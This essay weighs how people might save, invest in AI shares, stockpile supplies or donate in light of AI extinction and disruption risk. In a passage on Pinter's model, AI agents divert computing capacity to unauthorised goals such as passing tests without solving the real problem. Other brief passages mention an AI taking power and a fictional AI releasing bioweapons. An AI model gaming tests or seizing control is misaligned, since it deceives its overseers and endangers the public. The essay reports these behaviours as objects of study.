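The psychologist Paul Bloom once heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI making humanity extinct within about ten years. Afterwards Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, and the professor dodged the question. Bloom suspected that the belief had no effect on how the professor lived. Caplan and Cowen similarly treat the ordinary finances of people who predict doom as a sign that they don't really believe it.

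The charge is strong in the professor's case. At his figure of 99%, a ten-year loan costing 50% a year above inflation would be a bargain, and he could expect almost no benefit from a pension he couldn't touch for decades. If he was saving as usual, either he didn't believe the figure or he wasn't acting on it.

The argument has much less force against most people who worry about AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% should, by the saving formula, still save most of what they otherwise would, and has little reason to borrow. Someone who is sure of extinction by 2050 but has no idea when it will come may reasonably turn down a loan due in ten years. Someone who also fears a disaster they could survive has a reason to hold more cash. Others may want to keep their money for efforts to prevent extinction, or may worry that officials won't listen to a campaigner who has remortgaged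 their house to spend the money before the end.

Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction. If people say that the world is definitely ending very soon, it is fair to check whether they act on it. If they say it might end and that the date is hard to know, much of their behaviour should stay normal, and asking why they haven't changed it becomes a "gotcha". He adds that a person needs far less certainty to warn others about a danger than to stake their finances on it. He is right, since a mistaken warning does much less harm than a debt that can't be repaid.

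Even a justified charge of hypocrisy is evidence about the person, not the danger. People at risk of Huntington's disease who planned as though they were healthy were no less likely to develop it. A professor's pension contributions are a reason to give less weight to his 99% estimate, but they aren't evidence about what AI will do.

### Interest rates as a measure of belief

Economists have asked the same question of investors as a group. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving available, borrowers have to offer more for it. In the simplest version of the theory,

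real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + risk aversion × growth in spending

If growth rose from 2% to 10% a year, interest rates would rise by about 8 percentage points, assuming logarithmic utility. Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in early 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong.

Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks this rules out any confident expectation of 30% growth in the near future, but says a rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect. Belief in extinction risk would also be hard to detect, because even if every investor expected a 10% risk over the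 next decade, the formula would add only about one percentage point to the rate.

Ordinary borrowing could easily account for a change of that size. By August the 30-year real rate was around 3%, and *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that investors blamed heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments for the rise in yields. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, double the total for 2025. Brooks instead blames government deficits, because a measure of very long-term rates didn't fall during the November sell-off. In an earlier scare, on 15 October, the yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.1 percentage points. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) links that drop to fears about AI and growth.

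*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) offers a more careful test, examining US government bonds around 30 dates on which leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. If a lower chance of extinction or limitless plenty explained the whole effect, investors would have had to cut that chance by about 0.1 points a year at each release, or nearly 3 points over all 30. It is hard to see why faster progress would lower their estimate so much. Andrews and Farboodi also found that ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. Since both would be equally worthless after extinction,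 a change in that risk can't fully explain the results.

There are several other possible explanations. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains in such a model go to owners of risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so save more. Another possibility is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the gain. A third is that faster growth would make government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

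The effect may be less general than it looks. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added open models, which anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones, so the overall effect was almost zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

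Investors who privately expect extinction also have little reason to correct the market. They could bet on rising interest rates, but they would profit only if others came to agree with them while there was still time to spend the winnings, which is also the problem with shorting shares. A low interest rate is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. A high rate would also be ambiguous, since the simple theory predicts it both when investors expect to be dead and when they expect to be rich. The difference matters to the nurse because her investments are worthless in the first case and might be her only income in the second.

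## The holding of AI shares: preparing for a future in which work loses its value

Some people buy shares in AI companies because they expect AI to take over their work. If machines can do a nurse's job for less than she can live on, she loses her wages, but the companies that own the machines may become far more valuable. Shares in those companies hedge against her lost wages because they pay most when she most needs the money.

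### How the hedge works

Suppose the nurse has put aside $20,000 to spend in a single year a decade from now, and can keep it in cash or buy AI shares. She will earn $60,000 that year in the ordinary future, but only $20,000 in the transformed one, where AI has pushed down her wages. The shares will be worth $14,000 in the ordinary future, where AI has disappointed investors, and $28,000 in the transformed one. Extinction doesn't affect the comparison, just as it didn't for the bank and the banknotes. We also ignore a survivable disaster, to keep the example to two futures.

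| Future | Chance | Wages | Wages plus cash | Wages plus AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | $60,000 | $80,000 | $74,000 |
| Transformed | 30% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $48,000 |

At these odds the shares are worth the same as the cash on average, but they are better for the nurse because they move money from the richer future to the poorer one. With logarithmic utility, each extra dollar is worth twice as much to her there. The benefit is equivalent to having 3.4% more to spend in both futures, and she would still do slightly better with the shares even if they were worth 7% less in each. A hedge can be worth buying even if it loses money on average, as fire insurance usually does.

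But her savings are too small to replace her wages. To have the same amount in both futures, she would need about $57,000 of shares, almost three times what she has.

The hedge also works only if the shares rise in the future where wages fall. AI could take the nurse's job while the profits go to companies whose shares she doesn't own, or while competition between AI companies leaves little profit for anyone. If there is more than about a 9% chance that her shares are worthless in the transformed future, she is better off keeping all her money in cash than putting all of it in the shares. Cash is also safer for an engineer at an AI company, who may lose a job and see the shares fall in the same month if AI disappoints.

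### What money buys in a transformed future

The example assumes that an extra $8,000 would matter to the nurse after AI has transformed the economy. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and robots, thinks it wouldn't. In a podcast interview of 6 January 2026, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he advised listeners not to "worry about squirreling money away for retirement", saying it won't matter in 10 or 20 years. In October he wrote on X that saving for the distant future was "pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance". Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money Is "Pointless"*, calls this staggering hypocrisy, but Musk's fortune doesn't affect whether the advice is right.

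Musk's argument is about prices, which depend on the amount of money relative to the goods and services it can buy. If AI and robots increase output faster than governments create money, prices fall, and in his view people will eventually be able to have whatever they want. But falling prices also make every saved dollar buy more, and they don't help people who have no money. Savings become unnecessary only if people who have lost their wages receive money or goods from another source. Musk calls this "universal high income". When the podcast's host, Peter Diamandis, asked how it would work, Musk admitted that he hadn't "got this all figured out". He was also assuming that AI turns out to be benign, and he expects social unrest along the way.

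The economist Ioana Marinescu worries that people who profit from AI will ask, after the fact, why they should pay for everyone else's problems, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*. Marinescu adds that nobody yet knows who will win and who will lose, which is a good reason to agree now on how to share the gains. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once favoured a universal basic income but now prefers "collective ownership".

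The opposing view is that what people have will depend on the capital they own. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that labour and capital have so far complemented each other. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. The rich therefore couldn't go on accumulating capital without making workers more valuable. A robot that can swing the hammer removes that limit. In Patel's summary of the essay, full automation will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control "all the galaxies". Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, scrutinises the claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

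A fall in labour's share of income needn't make workers poor. If that share fell from 60% to 6% while output grew twentyfold, total wages would still double. Owning capital may not be enough to protect people, since small shareholders depend on much richer and more powerful people continuing to respect small shareholdings.

Mowshowitz thinks some of these worlds would need no preparation, while in others it would be very important to start with capital, which is a reason to split the transformed future in two. Suppose the nurse's 30% is made up of a 15% chance of plenty for everyone, where extra money is worth nothing to her, and a 15% chance of the low-wage world in the table. The shares now pay out partly in a world where she has no use for the money, so cash becomes slightly better than the shares. With these figures, the shares are worth buying only if the low-wage world has more than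 a 17% chance. So if Musk is right about abundance, people have less reason to hold AI shares as well as less reason to save.

### When everyone saves for a larger share

People who think capital will decide who has what have a reason to save as much as they can before AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models what happens if everyone does this. (Maresca's later model, in which safe interest rates fall, makes different assumptions.)

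Households in the 2025 model work and save, knowing that AI may arrive in any year. When it does, it replaces all human labour at once. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI now does it, and the earnings go to the households that control the AI. A household's share depends on its wealth at that moment and never changes afterwards. If *k* is its capital, then

share of AI labour = *k*^λ / (the sum of *k*^λ over all households)

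The number λ sets how much a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At 0, every household gets the same share, as if the government had given each one an AI worker to replace its lost earnings. At 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour, and at higher values the richest get an even larger share. Maresca leaves open whether the wealthy would gain this advantage through markets or politics.

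If two households have $100,000 each and λ is 1, each would get half of the AI labour. If one saves another $20,000, its share rises to 54.5% and the other's falls to 45.5%. If both save another $20,000, each still gets half, but each has spent $20,000 less. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each household has a reason to save more whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both do.

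Maresca assumes that growth jumps to 30% a year once AI arrives. If λ is 0, households expect to be so much richer later that they run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, which is roughly what Musk recommends. If λ is 1, they start by saving around 80% of economic output. Maresca calls these rates extreme and expects borrowing limits and differences of opinion about AI to moderate them in practice.

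One-year interest rates start at about 10% or 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival the households believe, compared with about 3% when λ is 0. Rates are high because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so lenders want to be paid for giving up the chance to own more capital when AI arrives. This keeps rates high even though so much saving would normally push them down. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only one or two percentage points.

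In the model, 30-year interest rates are also above 12%, about four times the actual US rate. Most investors are evidently not competing to build up wealth in this way, either because they don't expect AI to take over all labour soon or because they don't expect wealth to decide who benefits.

Nobody gains from the race in the model, because the households start out identical and save identical amounts. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less. Real households differ, and a surgeon who can put away half her salary would gain at the expense of a nurse who spends most of hers on rent. If people compete for something in limited supply, such as existing AI shares, the extra demand raises the price, and those who already own the shares also gain.

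### The shares that households can't buy

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) examines the price of protection. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline and a preface, and AI agents wrote the rest. In the paper's model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can produce. If one occurs, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household has 25% less to spend. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%, and their dividends more than triple. Households know this in advance, so they bid up the price of AI shares.

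The table gives the price of a share for each dollar of yearly dividends, assuming a risk aversion of 4.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The risk of extinction makes AI shares less valuable relative to other shares, because it lowers the chance that anyone will be alive to collect the higher dividends.

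Even households that own AI shares remain exposed, because much of the new wealth would go to founders, early investors and the owners of companies that don't exist yet, and an ordinary household can't buy those stakes. The venture fund Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion stake in Anthropic, according to a *Fortune* headline, but most people had no way to invest in Anthropic while it was private. In the model, if households could buy a part of everything that AI will enrich, they could protect themselves fully and AI shares would lose most of their extra value.

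In the model, at a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, buyers pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of any other dividends. The hedge may be worth that price to someone whose job is more exposed to AI than most, but someone with a safer job or a good public pension has less reason to pay it. Many savers also own more AI shares than they realise because, as Chen notes, the S&P 500 index of large American companies already has substantial exposure to AI.

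Government transfers could protect people better than shares do. In one example, output grows tenfold but the household's spending halves. The government then takes 30% of what the AI owners would have consumed and wastes 27% of the proceeds. The household still ends up with three and a half times its original spending. This supports half of Musk's case, in that such a world would have more than enough for everyone, but a government would still have to share it out.

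The paper also argues that people who can't hedge may want to stop AI even if it would probably make them richer. In its example, a good singularity is more than twice as likely as a bad one, yet a very cautious household would give up 1% of its consumption forever to prevent both. The general result behind the example contains an error, which Chen acknowledges in the preface. It holds only if extinction is left out, because the formula scores extinction at zero and every possible life below zero, so dying counts as an improvement. The underlying idea is still plausible, since someone who can't insure against a loss has more reason to avoid the gamble.

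### Does buying shares change the odds?

Buying AI shares may also influence the future that the nurse is protecting herself from. Mowshowitz objects that investing in AI companies gives them more money and more ambition, which speeds up the technology he thinks may kill everyone. In 2023 he advised readers not to invest in any AI company that could be short of funds. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft because they had practically unlimited cash and their share prices hardly affected what they could spend, but he didn't extend it to Facebook.

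Some of the same companies have now borrowed heavily to build data centres, which makes the exception look weaker, but a company that can easily borrow billions still doesn't depend on the nurse's money. If she buys existing shares, her money goes to the previous owner. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it a little easier to raise money and attract staff with shares. If she buys new shares when a company first sells them to the public, the company may get her money directly.

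A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an extra $1 trillion of funding for AI companies would raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and smaller sums would raise it in proportion. If all of the nurse's $20,000 reached the companies as new funding, it would raise the chance by 2 in 10 billion. That is far too little to affect her own prospects, but across eight billion people it comes to 1.6 expected deaths. If she bought existing shares and only a hundredth of her money had the same effect, it would be 0.016 expected deaths. The true numbers could be much smaller, or zero if the funding went to safer systems. Still, someone who believes that faster AI development is very dangerous has a serious moral reason to hedge in some other way.

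Small effects can also add up to a noticeable loss for the investors themselves. If ten million households each provided $20,000 of new funding, the chance of extinction would rise by 0.2 percentage points on the same assumptions. The nurse scores the ordinary future at 70 and extinction at 10, so the added risk would lower her expected utility by 0.12 points, of which her own purchase accounts for about a hundred-millionth of a point. If the hedge is worth 0.1 points to each household, each does better by buying, but they would all be better off if nobody bought, because the combined loss of 0.12 points exceeds the hedge's value.

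Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, builds a full economic model around this problem. Households own firms, which install computing capacity and hand it over to AI agents. The agents do useful work with some of the capacity and divert the rest to a task the owners didn't authorise, such as passing a performance test without solving the real problem. Diversion makes a common loss more likely, in which everyone loses part of their income. If *X* is the total capacity diverted across the economy, the probability of the loss is

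*q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*)

where ξ sets how dangerous diversion is. Each investor takes the possibility of a loss into account when deciding what AI capacity is worth. But no single investor can noticeably change *X*, so each treats *q* as fixed. When all of them install more capacity, the agents divert more in total and *q* rises.

Investors also overlook two other effects. When all firms expand, they compete for the same workers and push up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and diversion more attractive to the agents. The growing risk of a loss also makes diversion more attractive, because a loss would reduce the firm's profits but not the agent's test score. In the single-industry version of the model, a small coordinated cut in capacity therefore makes people better off if the feedback between risk and diversion isn't too strong. In Pinter's illustration, firms install 1 unit of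 capacity when the best amount would be about 0.86, and cutting below that would do harm.

With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose one makes software and the other makes devices. If the device makers install more AI capacity and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The software agents then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion may fall. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry makes people better off, but the same charge in the other makes them worse off. A government would need to know a great deal about both industries to choose which one to charge.

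The model doesn't show that people are buying too many AI shares today. Pinter asked several leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied that agents divert relatively little and that the common risk adds little to that amount, at least for now. In the version closest to the nurse's situation, where households build up AI capacity by saving over many years, Pinter leaves open whether they invest too much.

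If they do, the nurse can't solve the problem by staying out of the market. She would lose her hedge and barely reduce the risk, which is the usual difficulty when people can free-ride on others' restraint.

In Pinter's model, the common loss reduces wages and dividends by the same fraction. The nurse's shares would therefore lose value together with her wages if AI caused a disaster, even though they would protect her if AI did her job well.

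## The emergency stockpile: disasters that preparation can help a person survive

If a cyberattack cut off power and water for two weeks, AI shares would not help the nurse. She would need drinking water, food, medicines and cash, all of which she can store beforehand. Norman (2026) discusses such preparation in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Stored food won't help if AI kills everyone, and there is little need for it if life carries on much as usual. Preparation is therefore useful only in the disasters in between, which Norman calls the "messy middle". The main examples are an AI-enabled pandemic far worse than COVID-19 and AI-enabled cyberattacks on essential services. Norman also mentions riots, a war connected with AI, and a rogue system that causes havoc on the internet before someone contains it.

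Norman recommends cheap preparations that are useful in many situations and don't depend on predicting exactly what will happen. These include storing enough food, water, medicine and batteries for a week or two, and buying a reusable respirator (a tight-fitting mask with replaceable filters), which costs roughly £20 to £40. Norman also suggests stronger passwords, an offline copy of important files, and an agreed way for relatives to check that an urgent request for money is genuine. This should take perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds, and Norman would then go back to helping prevent the disasters.

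### How likely is the middle?

Jeff Kaufman, who recommended the respirator on Norman's list, expects most futures with extremely capable AI to be either very good or very bad. In *Personal AI Planning*, he says his choices outside work therefore matter most if AI is only about as transformative as the internet. He saves for retirement and books dance gigs a year or more ahead, though he thinks some things are probably worth doing differently.

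*Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, a LessWrong post, argues that war, civil unrest or a breakdown of supply chains is more likely than extinction. Even an AI that tried to take power from humans wouldn't need to kill most of them, because it could control or destroy the institutions and infrastructure they depend on. Someone replied that AI will probably either not be that dangerous or be lethal despite any preparation, and that if it brought civilisation down slowly, there would be plenty of time to prepare.

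That reply leaves out disasters that people cause with AI's help. A group that used AI to design a virus or break into a power grid could do enormous damage without killing everyone, and might give no warning. Waiting is reasonable for things that will still be in the shops, but Norman points out that respirators could sell out quickly in a severe pandemic. Anyone who buys one now also avoids competing with hospitals for one later.

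### What the supplies are worth

Let *p* be the chance of such a disaster in the next ten years, *d*₀ a person's risk of dying in it without supplies, *d*₁ the risk with them, and *V* the value of her life in money. If the supplies cost *c*, they are worth buying when

*p* × (*d*₀ − *d*₁) × *V* + the expected value of avoided hardship > *c*

In an example with invented figures, a British office worker puts the chance of a disaster at 2% and thinks supplies would cut her risk of dying in it from 1% to 0.7%. She values her life at £2 million, which means she would pay about £2 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. The supplies are then worth 0.02 × 0.003 × £2,000,000, or £120, before counting any hardship they would spare her. The table shows how this value changes when we change one assumption at a time.

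| Change to the example | Value of the supplies over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | £120 |
| She values her life at £6 million | £360 |
| The chance of a disaster is 10% | £600 |
| The risk of death is 25% without supplies and 17.5% with them | £3,000 |
| The supplies don't affect her risk of death | £0 |

How much the stockpile reduces the risk of death matters most because it is the most uncertain. It depends on how deadly the disaster is and how well the supplies protect against it, and nobody has measured either.

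A very deadly disaster can justify preparation even if it is unlikely. *Do you want a first-principled preparedness guide*, another forum post, considers someone who expects a 25% chance of a catastrophe this century and thinks 15% of such catastrophes would be pandemics. It calculates that this person's yearly risk of dying in a pandemic is about 0.009%, compared with at most 0.006% from hurricanes for someone in Louisiana. The pandemic would have to kill about one person in four to produce that 0.009% risk. If supplies cut the risk by three tenths, as in our example, they would be worth £540 to the office worker over ten years, even though the chance of the pandemic happening in that time is under 0.4%.

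With her original figures, each percentage point off her risk of dying in a disaster is worth £400. A £30 respirator is worth buying if it lowers that risk by more than 0.075 points, or about one death per 1,300 people. Norman's whole programme is harder to justify. If she spends £300 and values a week of her time at £600, it has to lower her risk by 2.25 points, over seven times what the example assumes. A family does better because one person can do the research for everyone. With the pandemic figures, supplies would be worth £2,160 to a family of four, easily enough to justify the week.

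### Storms and power cuts

Sparing the office worker hardship in an AI disaster adds little to the value of the supplies. If she would pay £1,000 to avoid two miserable weeks without them, a 2% chance of needing them adds £20. Ordinary emergencies are milder but much more likely. If there is a 50% chance over ten years of a power cut in which the same supplies would save her £150 worth of trouble, they are worth another £75. The supplies therefore have some value even if life goes on as usual. So does Norman's advice on passwords, since people already lose money to fraud.

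The British government gives similar advice without mentioning AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), a three-year campaign began in October to help households cope with events such as severe weather. The campaign's front page, *Are you emergency ready?*, also mentions cyberattacks. Its checklist, *Be ready for emergencies*, recommends three days of food that needs no cooking and three litres of drinking water per person per day. It also includes a torch, a battery or wind-up radio, a charged power bank, cash, a first aid kit and essential medicines, but no respirator. A household that follows this advice already has much of what Norman recommends and only needs to decide whether to add a mask and more days of supplies.

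France, Ireland and the Netherlands also recommend three days. The usual reason is that emergency services may not reach everyone within the first 72 hours, as Pickering, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Promotion of ‘Grab Bags’ as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy*. Three days makes sense for a storm, when help can come from places the storm missed, but is less convincing for a cyberattack on the whole country, which is a reason to store more. Food is easier to store than water. National Geographic describes a $100 bucket of 150 servings, including 80 dinners and 30 breakfasts, with a shelf life of 25 years. Two weeks of drinking water for a family of four is 168 litres, which weighs 168 kilograms and would be awkward to keep in a small flat.

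It is hard to show that emergency kits work. Pickering and colleagues reviewed 31 articles on them and found gaps in the evidence on whether kits make households more resilient or reduce demand for essential services. In 22 of the articles, researchers used kit ownership as a measure of preparedness, which assumes that kits are useful.

Two surveys of hurricane survivors found no clear benefit. For *Does Preparedness Matter?* (2020), Clay, Goetschius and colleagues interviewed 1,114 households in New York City about two to three years after Superstorm Sandy. Those with a kit, a plan or a supply of medication were no less likely to have a bad outcome. People with an evacuation plan had 2.4 times the odds of saying they hadn't recovered, and those with a supply of prescription medicine were more likely to have used medical services. The plans and medicines probably didn't cause these outcomes,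 since people on flood-prone streets have more reason to make a plan, and people who keep prescription medicine are more likely to be ill already.

After Hurricane Ian struck Florida, Rumph, Kieszak and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,342 survey responses in *Emergency supply kits and medical self-sufficiency*. The odds that someone left home for medicine were 1.27 times as high in households with a kit as in those without one. The margin of error ran from 0.81 to 2.02, so the kits could have helped a little, made no difference or been associated with worse results. The researchers also didn't know which medicines the kits contained.

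Neither survey measured whether stored food and water kept people from going hungry or thirsty, which is the most obvious reason to store them. *The Effectiveness of Two Interventions for Improving Knowledge of Emergency Preparedness* reports that many people did run short after Sandy, or had no power or heat. Nine litres of water should help when the taps run dry, but the surveys don't support the assumption that a general kit prevents illness or death. If the office worker's supplies lowered her risk of death by only 0.1 points instead of 0.3, they would be worth £40 plus the avoided hardship. That would justify buying a few extra tins and bottles, but not spending a week of her time.

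### Private bunkers

Some rich people have prepared on a far larger scale. A flat in the Survival Condo Project, a converted missile silo in Kansas, costs $3 million and sits behind nearly three metres of reinforced concrete, according to *Μέσα στα καταφύγια των δισεκατομμυριούχων* (Tsavalos, 2026), a Greek article on billionaires' shelters. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is building an estate in Hawaii at a projected cost of over $270 million. It includes a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter with its own energy and food supplies, according to planning documents that Wired obtained and Stacy (2026) summarised in *The Bunker Class*.

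The Kansas flat costs about as much as the value the office worker puts on her whole life, so it could hardly be worth buying for her at any realistic odds. It may be a sensible purchase for a billionaire. Spending $3 million out of $10 billion takes the same share of a person's wealth as spending $30, about the price of a respirator, out of $100,000.

A bunker could protect its owner from radioactive fallout, infection or riots if they reached it in time. These dangers usually fade, so the supplies only have to last until it is safe to come out. But the owner may still depend on people outside. Wealthy people have asked the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff where to build their shelters. He tells them that their neighbours have to survive too. Otherwise, he says in Tsavalos's article, the neighbours will drag them out and kill them.

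A hostile superintelligence would be much harder to outlast, because it could search for survivors or simply wait until they ran out of food. In the bleaker version of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of a race to build superintelligence, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones then kill the few people left, including those in bunkers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that this outcome is far from certain, and considers what would happen if defenders also had advanced AI. If they could stop the drones, a bunker might save its owner, but the owner would be relying mainly on the defenders, as would everyone else.

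Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made a similar point. Asked whether he had a bunker, he said he had "structures" but that "none of this is gonna help if AGI [artificial general intelligence] goes wrong", Business Insider reports. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." According to Fortune (2025), which draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he thought the scientists would need protection because governments everywhere would want the technology. Futurism's *Just in Case* instead treats such plans as a sign that the technology elite fears uncontrollable AI. A bunker is more likely to keep out people than an uncontrollable AI.

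### Does private safety weaken prevention?

People who feel safe may do less to prevent a disaster. Suppose a new law would lower the chance of a survivable disaster from 2% to 1%. If the office worker has no supplies, the law is worth £200 to her (0.01 × 0.01 × £2,000,000). If she has supplies, she has less to fear from the disaster, so the law is worth only £140 to her and her personal reason to support it is 30% weaker.

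The effect almost disappears if the law also makes extinction less likely. Cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth another £20,000 to her whether or not she has supplies, so her supplies reduce the law's total value only from £20,200 to £20,140, or by 0.3%. A bunker is more worrying, because its owner may believe it also protects against extinction. If that owner runs an AI company, this false sense of safety could affect everyone.

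Economists have studied a similar problem with insurance. Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance can encourage self-protection, because a customer who makes a loss less likely may pay a lower premium. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, attribute that finding to unusual assumptions about insurers' expenses. In their model, when insurance is fairly priced, a government subsidy for a fixed percentage of the price leads people to buy more insurance and protect themselves less, while a fixed subsidy per unit of cover doesn't change self-protection. A stockpile has no premium that falls as AI becomes safer, so it lacks the incentive for prevention that insurance can provide.

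In a model by Lohse and colleagues, people who can buy private insurance contribute less to precautions that protect a whole group, such as police patrols. But in the model, the temptation to free-ride on others' contributions always reduces them by more than the insurance does. If AI safety works the same way, free-riding is a bigger obstacle than private stockpiles. The comparison is imperfect because the model assumes that losses strike people independently, whereas an AI disaster would hit many at once. Lohse and colleagues cite other work on shared risks, in which one person's protective effort gives others more reason to do the same, though everyone still does too little.

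Private precautions can also help or harm other people directly. Lakdawalla and Zanjani note that terrorists may attack someone else if their first target is well protected. Better passwords might likewise send a hacker to a neighbour. Stored food is more likely to help the neighbours. The Cabinet Office expects prepared households to reduce the pressure on emergency services, which can then help people who need more support.

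Preparing could even help prevention by making warnings more believable. The LessWrong post on preparing for the apocalypse describes its author meeting the same disbelief as people who predict doom but keep saving for retirement. Learning to live without electricity or supply chains would show that the concern is sincere. But the author also worries that people associate preppers with conspiracy theories, which could make warnings about AI easier to dismiss. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

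The AI researcher Tegan Maharaj gives a simpler reason to do both. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Maharaj recalls thinking in 2016 that it might be possible to avoid every AI disaster, an idea that now seems naive. If some disasters will happen despite the best efforts to prevent them, it makes sense to prepare. Maharaj has also met people who almost hope for a disaster because they think nothing else will make the public understand the risks. On that view, reducing the harm from a disaster could delay action, but Maharaj doubts that a disaster would have the effect these people hope for, given how the world has responded to climate change.

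Stockpiling and prevention compete more directly for time and money. If Norman spends an evening comparing water containers, he can't spend it campaigning for safer AI, so he has good reason to limit his stockpiling. The loss depends on how much one more campaigner could achieve.

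## A donation, a vote or a change of career: can one person lower the risk?

Suppose the nurse gives $100 to a group campaigning for stricter AI laws, and her gift lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. If the nurse values her own life at that rate, the reduction in her own risk is worth one cent to her. But her gift lowers the risk for everyone else too, and across eight billion people that saves eight lives in expectation.

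### Who gains from a safer world

For her own sake, she should keep the $100. The gift would be worth $100 to her only if it lowered the risk by at least one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times its assumed effect. A change of career is even harder to justify on selfish grounds. If she left nursing for a job in AI safety and gave up $20,000 a year for 25 years, she would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least five percentage points for the move to be worth it to her.

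The answer changes if she cares about other people even slightly. If $100 saves eight expected lives, each costs $12.50, so the gift is worthwhile if a stranger's life matters to her at least one 800,000th as much as her own. Most people care more than that, though they may doubt that $100 saves so many lives.

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, applies this idea to human survival. If all eight billion people valued their lives as the nurse values hers, her gift would be worth $80 million to them and one cent to her. Each person does best by letting others pay, so people pay too little in total. Governments have the same problem. Australia has about one 300th of the world's people, so a government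 that cared only about Australians would ignore almost all the benefit of its spending on AI safety. Leigh adds that a voter gains almost nothing personally from studying the danger, because one person has little influence over it.

Believing that extinction is likely can further weaken the selfish reason to prevent it. Like any other risk of dying, extinction risk makes a selfish person more impatient. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that it therefore also makes them less willing to invest in preventing extinction. If the nurse escaped this catastrophe but had a 50% chance of dying in another soon afterwards, her one cent would shrink to half a cent. This depends on the danger continuing. If humanity faces a single dangerous decade and is safe afterwards, someone who survives it gains the rest of a normal life.

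### What one vote can do

Statisticians' work on voting suggests that even an effect of one in a billion can be estimated. A vote's effect on the risk is the chance that it decides the election, multiplied by the difference the winner makes. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) calculated this chance for the 2008 US presidential election from polls taken shortly before it. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. If the better candidate would have lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a vote in those states lowered it by one in a billion. The average American's chance was 1 in 60 million, which on the same assumption comes to 1.3 lives saved in expectation. The chance varies by state, and for the 2016 election Gelman (2016) put it at 1 in 2 million in Pennsylvania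 and close to nothing in Oklahoma.

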